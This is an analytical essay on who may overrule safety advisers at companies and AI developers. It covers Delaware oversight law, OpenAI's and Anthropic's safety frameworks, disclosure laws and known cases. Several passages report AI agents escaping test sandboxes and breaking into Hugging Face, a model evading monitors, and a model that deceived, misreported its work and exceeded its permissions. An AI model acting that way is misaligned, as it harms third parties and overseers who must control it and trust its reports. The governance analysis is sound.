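A written record of rejected advice lets directors question the decision while they can still change it. It may also end up in a lawsuit. How much it harms the directors depends on what else the records show:

| What the records show | Usual result at the early stage of a Delaware lawsuit |
| --- | --- |
| The board had no process for hearing about the company's main safety risk | The case goes ahead, as at Blue Bell and Boeing |
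| The board had a process, but the warning didn't reach it | The court dismisses the case |
| The warning reached the directors, and they dealt with it | The court dismisses the case |
| The warning reached the directors, and they knowingly ignored it | The case goes ahead |

A director who cares only about liability is about as well protected from it in the second row as in the third, and the second takes less work. Such a director would want a safety committee that meets regularly, but not necessarily one that hears much bad news. But directors who deliberately avoid monitoring their own system also breach the duty.

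Keeping no records is risky for a board. At Boeing, missing minutes counted against the directors. The company gave the shareholders more than 44,100 documents, and Zurn wrote that if they contained nothing to clear the directors on a point, she could reasonably infer that no such evidence existed.

But candid records can also be used as evidence against directors. Five days after the second crash, the director Arthur Collins emailed a colleague to propose devoting a whole board meeting to quality, and added that every board meeting at another company where they had both been directors had begun with product safety. The judge treated the emails as direct evidence that directors knew what they should have been doing. A phone call would have left no such evidence, but it probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because she was also willing to infer the same knowledge from the board's lack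 of any safety process.

Law firms responded by telling directors to write more down. Weil Gotshal's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) says the case depended on what the board did not do, "or at least did not document doing". The firm's version for Columbia Law School's blog (2021) stresses keeping records in a form the company can give to shareholders. Jones Day's *Delaware Court Reinforces Directors Oversight* (2019) had already advised companies after the Blue Bell decision to make sure their records showed safety as a clear priority. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) also draws lessons from the case for directors, who may be personally liable.

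This advice shows what lawyers recommend, but not whether boards followed it. Directors could follow it by recording that they "discussed safety for 40 minutes", which would help in court but wouldn't show whether management had rejected a warning. A more useful meeting record would include the safety advice, the decision and the reasons for it. It would probably also protect directors, since Delaware courts rarely punish a board that considered a risk and made a judgment about it.

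Managers have less reason to record rejected warnings when the company doesn't require it. A manager who writes down an engineer's warning and the reason for rejecting it creates evidence that a future plaintiff could use, and gets little in return. Under a reporting duty, leaving out the note would break a rule, so the manager would also risk something by staying silent.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can usually demand before suing, mainly to formal ones such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. An email like Collins's would now be harder to obtain at that stage. Directors may write more frankly to each other as a result, but they also have a new reason to keep awkward warnings out of the board papers. Researchers could check whether more warnings are being left out by comparing companies' internal safety logs with their board papers before and after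 the change.

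## Who may overrule safety advisers at AI developers, and who must be told?

Boeing's directors missed the early warnings about the 737 MAX partly because the company had no rule for reporting safety concerns to them. The largest AI developers have written rules for this. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they test new AI models for dangerous abilities and what protections they require before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

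A framework can set strict standards and still let the chief executive reject the advice of the people who check whether a model meets them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each cover the rules on who decides in about a page.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Staff experts who write and criticise a Risk Report, usually with some outside feedback |
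| Who decides | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The board, through its ordinary power over the chief executive |
| Who must approve first | Nobody else | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role |
| Who hears that the decision-maker rejected advice | Nobody automatically, though the board's safety committee can demand reports and staff can ask for a summary of the advice | The board and the Trust, which receive the decision and the internal feedback |
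| What the public sees | Test results and the reasons for releasing a major model | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some passages removed |

### OpenAI's advisory group

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. The framework calls this a High capability, and OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones.

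At OpenAI, the advisory group's recommendation goes to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, who can reject it or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster".

A rule of this kind makes sense because an advisory group that could delay its answer forever would in effect have a veto. But the group is supposed to review every release that the framework covers, and OpenAI's rule lets the chief executive bypass it on any of them, even when it isn't stalling, without having to tell anyone. A narrower rule could make the chief executive wait until the group has had the reports for, say, two weeks.

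The chief executive also has a lot of influence over who gives the advice. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. A chief executive who dislikes the group's advice can therefore choose new members when the terms end, without dismissing anyone. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible if it stops the group from recommending a six-month delay when a better filter would be enough, but it also gives members a reason to soften their advice.

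When it's unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group does have the final say. This makes it harder for a product team to avoid a review by describing a new model as a minor update.

It is less clear whether rejecting the group's advice could ever break OpenAI's own rules. The framework makes the group responsible for assessing whether the safeguards are good enough, but lets the chief executive accept "any residual risks". If the group found the safeguards inadequate and the chief executive released the model anyway, an employee could report a violation of the framework, and the chief executive could reply that the framework allows the release.

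### Who at OpenAI would find out

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse a release decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that the committee has the authority to delay a model's launch over safety concerns.

This is more power than most of the advisers in earlier sections had, but the committee can use it only if it knows about the disagreement. The framework gives it "visibility into processes", which might not include every rejected recommendation. The committee already has a right to information, which it could use to demand a report whenever the chief executive rejects the group's advice or decides without it.

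OpenAI records the reports the group receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. It does not promise to record why the chief executive disagreed, so a director who later reviewed the file might find the group's warning without the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it.

Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. Even if few of them ask, somebody inside the company would probably notice an override. If each of 1,000 employees had a 0.5% chance of asking about a particular model, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would ask would be over 99%. An employee who found that OpenAI had released a model against the group's advice could tell colleagues or, at greater risk, a journalist, and might complain or leave.

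OpenAI gives the public its reasoning for releasing a major model, along with any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". A recommendation that the chief executive rejected was arguably not decisive, so OpenAI could publish an accurate account of its reasons without mentioning that its advisers disagreed.

OpenAI may lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge the change and meet several other conditions. The public would not necessarily learn from this acknowledgement if OpenAI had rejected its advisers' view of whether a model met the requirements.

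### A framework under revision

OpenAI's rules are likely to change soon, because the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons. During testing, an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that its coming Astra model might have reached Critical, the framework's highest level of hacking ability.

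In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, two weeks after announcing a rewrite of the framework, the company designated Astra its first Critical model under the existing version.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the advisory group's role more loosely than the earlier framework does. It explains how the company judges whether its protections are sufficient at each stage, from training to public release, and says these determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee.

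"May" could mean that the group now sees only some of the releases it used to review. Its override rate would then be as hard to interpret as the FDA's, for the same reason. But the November statement also covers earlier decisions, such as whether employees can start using a model that is still in training. The 2025 framework sent the group fewer decisions of that kind, so optional review of them could add to its role. A blog post also doesn't replace the framework. The framework's new version should settle the matter if it lists which decisions must go to the group.

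Requiring written safety documentation could also make it easier to see when managers ignore a safety problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The goal is a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, about how risky something is. A manager who wanted to continue would have to produce the argument first, and an auditor could check whether it existed and who had accepted it. OpenAI is still writing the rules.

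### Anthropic sends the criticism upstairs

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy doesn't set up a standing safety committee. Instead, company experts write a Risk Report on its models, and other employees look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and what to do about the models.

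The officer's job includes approving decisions to develop or release models, so an officer who objected could presumably withhold approval. That would make the officer the only safety adviser at either company with something like a veto. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree, or who can appoint or remove the officer.

After approving a report, the two must "promptly" send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission. This is much closer to a reporting duty than anything in OpenAI's framework. The directors receive the criticism itself, rather than the chief executive's summary of it, without having to ask. Under such a rule, Boeing's directors could have read the safety analysis after the first crash.

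The feedback is still incomplete because Anthropic asks its internal reviewers about flaws in the method, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, but not about whether it should release the model. A reviewer may write that the tests for sabotage were too easy without recommending a delay, and the chief executive can then go ahead without having rejected any recommendation. Norway's Council on Ethics has been in a similar position since November 2025. Anthropic's directors would have to judge for themselves whether a criticism was serious enough to justify a delay.

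Another problem is that the duty to notify the board is tied to Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months rather than with every release. A model can therefore come out between two reports. If it's significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks when it releases the model. If only employees use a model but it poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that it poses those risks. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to send the board the internal criticism of these separate analyses.

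The next full report must explain how Anthropic decided to start using such models internally and consider whether those decisions still seem reasonable. That could reveal a mistake to the directors and the public, though too late to prevent it.

### When competitors enter the argument

The rules are stricter when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on what other companies are doing. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report. For example, suppose Anthropic's experts think a new model could help well-funded terrorists, but two competitors already sell models that are just as dangerous. Both approvals would be required if the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger played a major role in the decision.

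When a developer justifies releasing a dangerous model by saying that its competitors have done so, the argument deserves extra scrutiny, because every developer can make it at once. If three developers each release a dangerous model for this reason, each may be right that stopping alone would make little difference, but the public would be safer if all three stopped.

The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the comparison played a major role. It will probably be the chief executive and the officer, since they approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it. They could avoid needing outside approval by leaving competitors out of the argument, but they would then have to claim that the model is safe enough on its own, which is harder to defend to the staff, the board and the Trust.

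Like the battery committee's veto, the Trust's power to refuse lasts only as long as the directors want it to, because the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust and doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must publish any new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders would know if the Trust had lost its power, but they might not know if the chief executive had rejected a warning under the old version.

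Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July. The rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Releasing a model without the protections it recommends for everyone therefore may not count as a departure from its own commitments.

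Some of the revisions gave the Trust more power. According to Anthropic (2026), the April version lets the Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and entitles it to regular briefings. The briefings matter because the Trust needs to know about a problem before it can ask for a review.

### What outsiders can see at Anthropic

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must describe noteworthy cases in which its safety practices changed from, or fell short of, those described in the previous report. It must also report any failure to meet the goals in its published safety plan. This works like "comply or explain", except that Anthropic's own plans replace the national code.

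In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged four instances in which it had not fully followed an earlier version of the policy. In one, it had finished its safety tests three days late. This is evidence that the company will report failures that are minor and easy to admit, but not that it would be equally open about a serious one.

The company must report only deviations from its published description of its safeguards, so a rejected warning need not appear in the report. If the security team advises against a release and the chief executive goes ahead, there is no deviation as long as the safeguards match that description. The internal feedback goes only to the board and the Trust. Directors could therefore be told of nearly every disagreement that someone puts in writing, and the public of almost none.

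Outside reviewers can partly fill this gap. Anthropic gives them a copy of the report with few or no redactions, and they publish their own assessment, including where they disagree. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company. But a full outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Otherwise, the company or the Trust decides whether to have one.

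The review may also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within another 30 days. Since the board normally gets the report after the chief executive has approved it, criticism could appear more than five weeks after the approval. Anthropic hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider a report.

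*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 commentary by thezvi, covers a public review by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR questioned the methods behind a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. Readers of such a review can see how far an outside expert disagrees with the company, but they can't see how far the company's own staff disagree.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review done before employees start using a new model. Another section contains a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the Trust, and the company plans to publish such a report every year. If the trustees thought management had ignored a serious warning, they could write about it in that commentary.

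Anthropic must also give the complete Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had to share the complete report with all employees who had ordinary clearance, but they now get a version with a few passages removed. The company explained that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. An expert who lost an argument could therefore criticise the decision, though a duty to keep company secrets might limit the details.

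About once a year, Anthropic has to hire an outside firm to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The firm doesn't judge whether the decisions were good, but it could test the reporting duty directly by checking, for a sample of Risk Reports, whether all the internal criticism reached the directors. A similar test isn't possible at OpenAI until it has such a duty.

### Other developers

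Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta each published a safety policy in February 2025. Google's policy had internal councils approve the plan for a model that neared a dangerous level of ability. At Microsoft, staff sent a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates, who made the final decision. Meta also left the decision to its leadership. The policies named the people who approve a release, but none required the company to tell the public when those people rejected advice.

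*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that xAI relies much more than most companies on numerical tests, which could make some breaches of its policy easier to notice. If a company promises to release a model only when it answers fewer than 5% of dangerous questions, and then publishes a result of 8%, anyone can see that it broke its rule, even if no adviser objected. But tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought to test for. Numerical limits also give a company a reason to choose an easier test, much as a chief executive might prefer a more lenient opinion from advisers.

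### Do the laws require disclosure?

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover their internal governance and how they review risk assessments before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A company could do all of this without revealing that its safety staff had advised against a release. Rejecting a warning isn't an incident unless something then goes wrong. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, similarly relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

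The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring disclosure. Companies that sign it must send the EU's regulator, the AI Office, a report on each of their most capable models, justifying the risks and describing how they decided to proceed. They must say whether input from outsiders informed the decision. A full description would probably mention any objections from the company's own safety group, but the code doesn't explicitly require companies to report them. The public would see a summary at most. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

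OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, supports this reading of the rules. The company wrote it to meet the basic requirements of both the Californian law and the European code. The closest it comes to a duty to disclose is a commitment to document the company's justification for accepting a model's risks, "as informed by recommendations from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and external experts". OpenAI doesn't explain what it would document if the group had recommended against accepting the risks. If its lawyers had thought that either set of rules required it to disclose an overruled recommendation, they would probably have included a procedure for doing so. This is only indirect evidence, because companies tend to read their legal duties narrowly.

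The same document requires much more disclosure for changes to the rules than for departures from advice. OpenAI must show important changes to the board's safety committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, who oversee these risks for EU purposes, and it must publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The public would therefore hear within a month if OpenAI abolished the Safety Advisory Group's role under this framework, but might never hear if the chief executive ignored the group's advice.

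The Californian law makes companies follow their published frameworks, so it matters which promises they put in them. OpenAI (2026) describes the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond current law. The legal document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on a release. A court would have to decide whether that reference legally binds OpenAI to respect the board's right to reverse a decision.

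Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a voluntary framework and addresses additional legal requirements in other documents. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company whose list of complaints thezvi reproduces, objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to send internal criticism to the board may have little legal force for those models, which outsiders know least about. A company could avoid this weakness by putting the duty to report overrides in the framework that the law requires it to follow.

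The Californian law may do more to inform directors through its whistleblower protections than through its rules on frameworks. Large developers must give employees who manage the most serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If the chief executive rejected an adviser's warning, the adviser could use this channel to reach the board. But the adviser has to choose to report, just as a British official has to choose to ask for a ministerial direction.

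## What is known of safety advice being followed or overruled at AI developers?

No AI developer appears to publish how often its leaders accept or reject safety advice about its models, so outsiders cannot calculate an override rate. Meta publishes its responses to its Oversight Board, but that board deals mainly with posts on Facebook and Instagram. The public knows of only a handful of cases, nearly all at OpenAI.

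| Decision | What happened to the advice | How outsiders learned of it | How long that took |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of GPT-4 in India | The test began before the safety board had reviewed the model | Press reports, then testimony in a lawsuit | More than three years for the testimony |
| Axon's taser drones for schools | Axon didn't ask for any, after its board had voted against a smaller plan | Axon's announcement, then resignations | A few weeks after the vote |
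| OpenAI's erotic chat mode | The advisers objected, and OpenAI planned to go ahead but then postponed it | A newspaper report | About two months |
| OpenAI's hacking tests in June 2026 | Staff advised that a test could continue, and it did | The victim's disclosure, then OpenAI's own account | Between about three weeks and two months |
| Two OpenAI models | The board's committee asked for delays and met no resistance | Testimony in a lawsuit | Unknown, but at most about two years |
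| Release of GPT-6 Astra | The advisory group made a recommendation, and leadership approved the release | OpenAI's safety report on the model | Same day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff found problems, and OpenAI held the model back | A newspaper report and a company statement | Before the planned release |

### Two delays, disclosed in court

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, has come closest to giving a count of how often safety advice is followed or overruled. According to Fortune (2025), he said in November 2025 that the committee could request a delay until a model had certain protections. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

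Six months later, in May 2026, Kolter answered the question under oath in a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The suit was brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that nobody had pushed back. On many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, and some of those requests had also caused delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls this encouraging but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

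If OpenAI granted both requests, two cases are still too few to show that it usually does so. A company that rejected half of all such requests would grant two in a row a quarter of the time. The requests were also more than advice, because OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the committee require protections and even halt a release. Kolter said that these agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. An executive who refused a request could therefore expect the committee to order what it had asked for.

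The requests for data may have mattered more than the two formal delays. A committee that keeps asking questions can hold up a launch without advising against it, and an override rate would not capture that influence. Nobody has disclosed how long these delays lasted.

The committee's influence also depends on what management tells it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's parent nonprofit, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano came from the US government's centre for AI standards, so the committee now has another member who can judge technical evidence independently.

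### Launches that didn't wait for advice

Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee at OpenAI, testified for Musk at the same trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch article, reports testimony that GPT-4 ran in India before it had been reviewed by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI had set up with its partner Microsoft. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she was concerned that the company needed to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful.

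This was a bypass rather than an overruling, since the board hadn't yet given any advice. If Campbell was right about the risk, the board would probably have approved the test, and skipping the review changed little except the timing. But a company that skips a review without consequences has less reason to wait the next time, when the model may be more dangerous.

Musk's lawyers chose this evidence to support his case, so they had reason to look for a review that OpenAI had skipped but not for any it had respected. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that the jury heard two other witnesses that day, a director who had voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and an expert on nonprofits, and that both also suggested OpenAI was failing its mission. Under questioning from OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than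 that of Musk's company, xAI.

Newspapers reported on the Indian test before the trial, but the sworn account came more than three years after GPT-4's public release in March 2023. It is less clear when and how OpenAI's directors heard about the test.

The public learned about Axon's taser drones much sooner because Axon announced the plan itself and the board members who resigned then revealed their earlier vote against a pilot. If Axon had quietly started a pilot, the members would have had to decide whether to disclose a confidential vote about a project the public didn't know existed.

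### The erotic chat mode

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, eight outside specialists who advise it on how its products affect users. Within hours, Altman announced on social media that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults, which surprised his staff.

OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on the planned erotic mode in January 2026. All the members objected, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access to the mode. One member, referring to people who had killed themselves after forming close bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to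 go ahead.

The council therefore gave its advice about three months after Altman, the chief executive, had publicly committed to the feature. He had also suggested that it would increase growth and revenue. Asking for advice so late probably made him less likely to take it seriously.

The council had good reason to worry about minors, because OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at times mistaken about 12% of them for adults. ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them as adults.

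In early March OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely. It said it wanted to work on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. It also said it would still release the mode.

At that point OpenAI had announced that it would override its advisers but hadn't done so. The council got what it wanted for the time being, but it may not have caused the postponement. An age check that let through one minor in eight was reason enough to wait, and employees had also raised concerns about compulsive use and increasingly extreme content.

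Even a perfect age check would address only one of the council's two objections. Adults can also become dependent on a chatbot, so OpenAI would still be going against part of the advice if it launched the mode.

### When the advice was to carry on

Following safety advice doesn't help if the advice is wrong. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. On 27 June staff who were investigating suspicious activity traced it to one of these tests, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain.

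The agents (copies of the models working on their own) crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the hacking tests three days later. The agents then got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, where they carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

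Anyone counting overrides would record the advice of 27 June as followed. The staff who gave it weren't a formal safety committee, and the public doesn't know whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. A committee that first hears of such a problem after the attack can only advise on how to respond. OpenAI has said the board's committee is overseeing its investigation.

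OpenAI reacted much faster in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system sent an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on the 25th and paused training and testing of its most powerful models. The summer's attack had already made the danger obvious, so the faster reaction doesn't show that staff warnings would have had the same effect before the attack.

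### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level of hacking ability, on 3 September 2026. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections, and had paused some of the training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI describes these delays as its own decision and doesn't credit a committee.

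OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, mentions the advisory group. It states in one sentence that an internal report on the protections informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the protections were sufficient for a public launch.

Readers can't tell from the sentence what the group recommended. It would be just as accurate if the group had asked for another month of testing and the leadership had refused, though the natural reading is that the group supported the launch. When an FDA committee splits 8 to 5, by contrast, everyone can see the vote and work out whether the agency went against the majority.

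OpenAI found Astra better behaved than its predecessor but harder to monitor. When researchers instructed it to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. The institute didn't test whether Astra would do so, and it had too little time to finish some of its other tests. The group's advisers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the new protections were good enough to launch without those results.

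OpenAI's Preparedness Framework couldn't settle such a disagreement because, as Not For Private Gain notes, it doesn't specify protections for a Critical model. The decision depended more than usual on the judgment of the group and the leadership, and the public has seen only the leadership's conclusion.

The board's committee probably reviewed Astra too, since Kolter had testified about a "final review" of models. OpenAI didn't mention the committee in its sentence about the recommendation and the decision, so the committee's view of this release is unknown.

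### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company had intended to launch it in October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking back.

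Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. It had improved at persisting when a task became difficult. The two are connected, because persistence makes a model more useful but can also lead it to work around obstacles that are meant to stop it.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model is the clearest public case of an AI developer giving up a planned release on safety grounds. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal called it a rare step for a major AI company. News reports disagree about whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Jain said the company would focus on making future models safer, which sounds more like a cancellation.

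OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee took part. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* attributes the concerns to the company's researchers, and Mint attributes them to its safety team. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's explanation but mentions neither body.

The case counts differently depending on who had the authority to stop the model. If the advisory group recommended against release and the chief executive agreed, it is an example of a decision-maker accepting costly advice. If Jain's team could stop the model without asking anyone, there was no advice to accept, and the case would not belong in an override rate.

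OpenAI also gave up less by holding the model back than it would have at most other times. Customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier. Altman had recently joined calls for the industry to slow down, the company had just paused its most advanced training, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A release that went wrong that week would have been especially embarrassing. In the override model's terms, the gain g was lower than usual and the loss c was higher. The decision may have been entirely sincere, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a competitor had just overtaken it and it was under little outside scrutiny.

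### Why some cases come to light and others don't

Overrides usually become public because somebody is unhappy about them. An adviser resigns, an employee talks to a journalist, or a former partner sues. Advice that the company follows becomes public mainly when the company wants credit for it or when a lawyer asks about it, as with Kolter.

Suppose a developer receives 100 safety recommendations and rejects 10. If one rejection in five leaks and one acceptance in fifty becomes known, the public hears of two rejections and about two acceptances, and the company appears to reject half the advice it receives. If instead only one rejection in twenty leaks and the company announces one acceptance in ten, the public hears of nine acceptances and probably no rejections, even though the company made the same decisions.

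Nobody knows how many recommendations OpenAI received or what share of its overrides leaked, so the known cases can't show which of these companies it resembles more. They do show that bypasses happen and that the board's committee has caused delays, but not how common either is.

The cases also become public at different speeds. OpenAI announced its restraint over GPT-6.1 Astra before the planned launch, while the sworn account of the Indian test took more than three years to appear. If that lag is typical, some overrides from 2026 won't become public until 2029 or later. Developers will therefore tend to look more cautious in the most recent year than they were, and a run of announced delays with no new scandals isn't yet evidence that they have started to listen more to safety advice.

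OpenAI appears so often in this record for similar reasons. A co-founder took it to court, where its directors and former staff had to answer questions. Two attorneys general negotiated conditions for its restructuring, which gave campaigners a list of promises to check. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has been through a comparable trial. Anthropic's rules don't require it to publish internal criticism, so outsiders could easily miss an override there. The lack of known cases at these companies is therefore very weak evidence of how they treat advice.

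OpenAI could remove some of this uncertainty without revealing how its models work. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include when and how the board's committee used its powers. The report could also include how many recommendations the Safety Advisory Group made and how many the leadership accepted, rejected or left undecided. In 2025 Kolter cited confidentiality when he declined to say whether the committee had delayed a release. In court he gave the number of formal requests without revealing which models they concerned, so a count need not disclose much about any product.

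## What does Meta's Oversight Board show, where some decisions bind and others do not?

Meta's Oversight Board reviews what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It has no say over the release of Meta's AI models, but it is a rare case of one board advising one company under two rules: Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts, but may reject its policy recommendations as long as it answers them in public.

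A case from September 2026 involved both a binding decision and non-binding advice. Someone had posted a video that used AI to imitate a Scottish politician's face and voice and add an invented statement about refugees. Meta left it up, partly because none of its trusted outside partners had flagged it. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board ruled that the video was hate speech, and Meta said it would take it down. The board also recommended broader rules on manipulated images. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that Meta had 60 days to respond to that advice.

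### From appeal to ruling

Users who lose an appeal to Meta have 15 days to appeal to the board. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 558,000 appeals in 2024 and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals.

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a committee of members picks the cases, and a panel of five studies each one. At least one panellist comes from the region the post mainly affects. The panel can ask Meta for more information, but Meta may decline if it decides the board doesn't reasonably need it. The whole board reviews the panel's draft before publication, normally within 90 days of announcing the case.

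Meta then has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless that could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, and act on them if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity.

Meta has 60 days to answer a recommendation. The limit used to be 30 days, according to Facebook (2020), as the company was then called. After the first rulings, Facebook warned in *Responding to the Oversight Board’s First Decisions* (2021) that it would need more than 30 days to assess the larger changes.

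Meta pays for the board through a trust and can't take the money back. Meta chooses the trustees, who formally appoint the members that the board proposes. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for a decision about content. Meta needs the consent of two-thirds of the members to take away a power it has given the board, a protection that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lacks.

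The board's future funding is less secure. Meta's latest contribution, $30 million, funds it through 2027, and Meta decides whether to pay more. Kate Klonick, a law professor who chronicled the board's creation, says in Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* that the funding makes members less willing to push back, because many would rather not give up the pay. If she is right, the board softens some of its advice before Meta sees it.

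### No known refusal of a ruling

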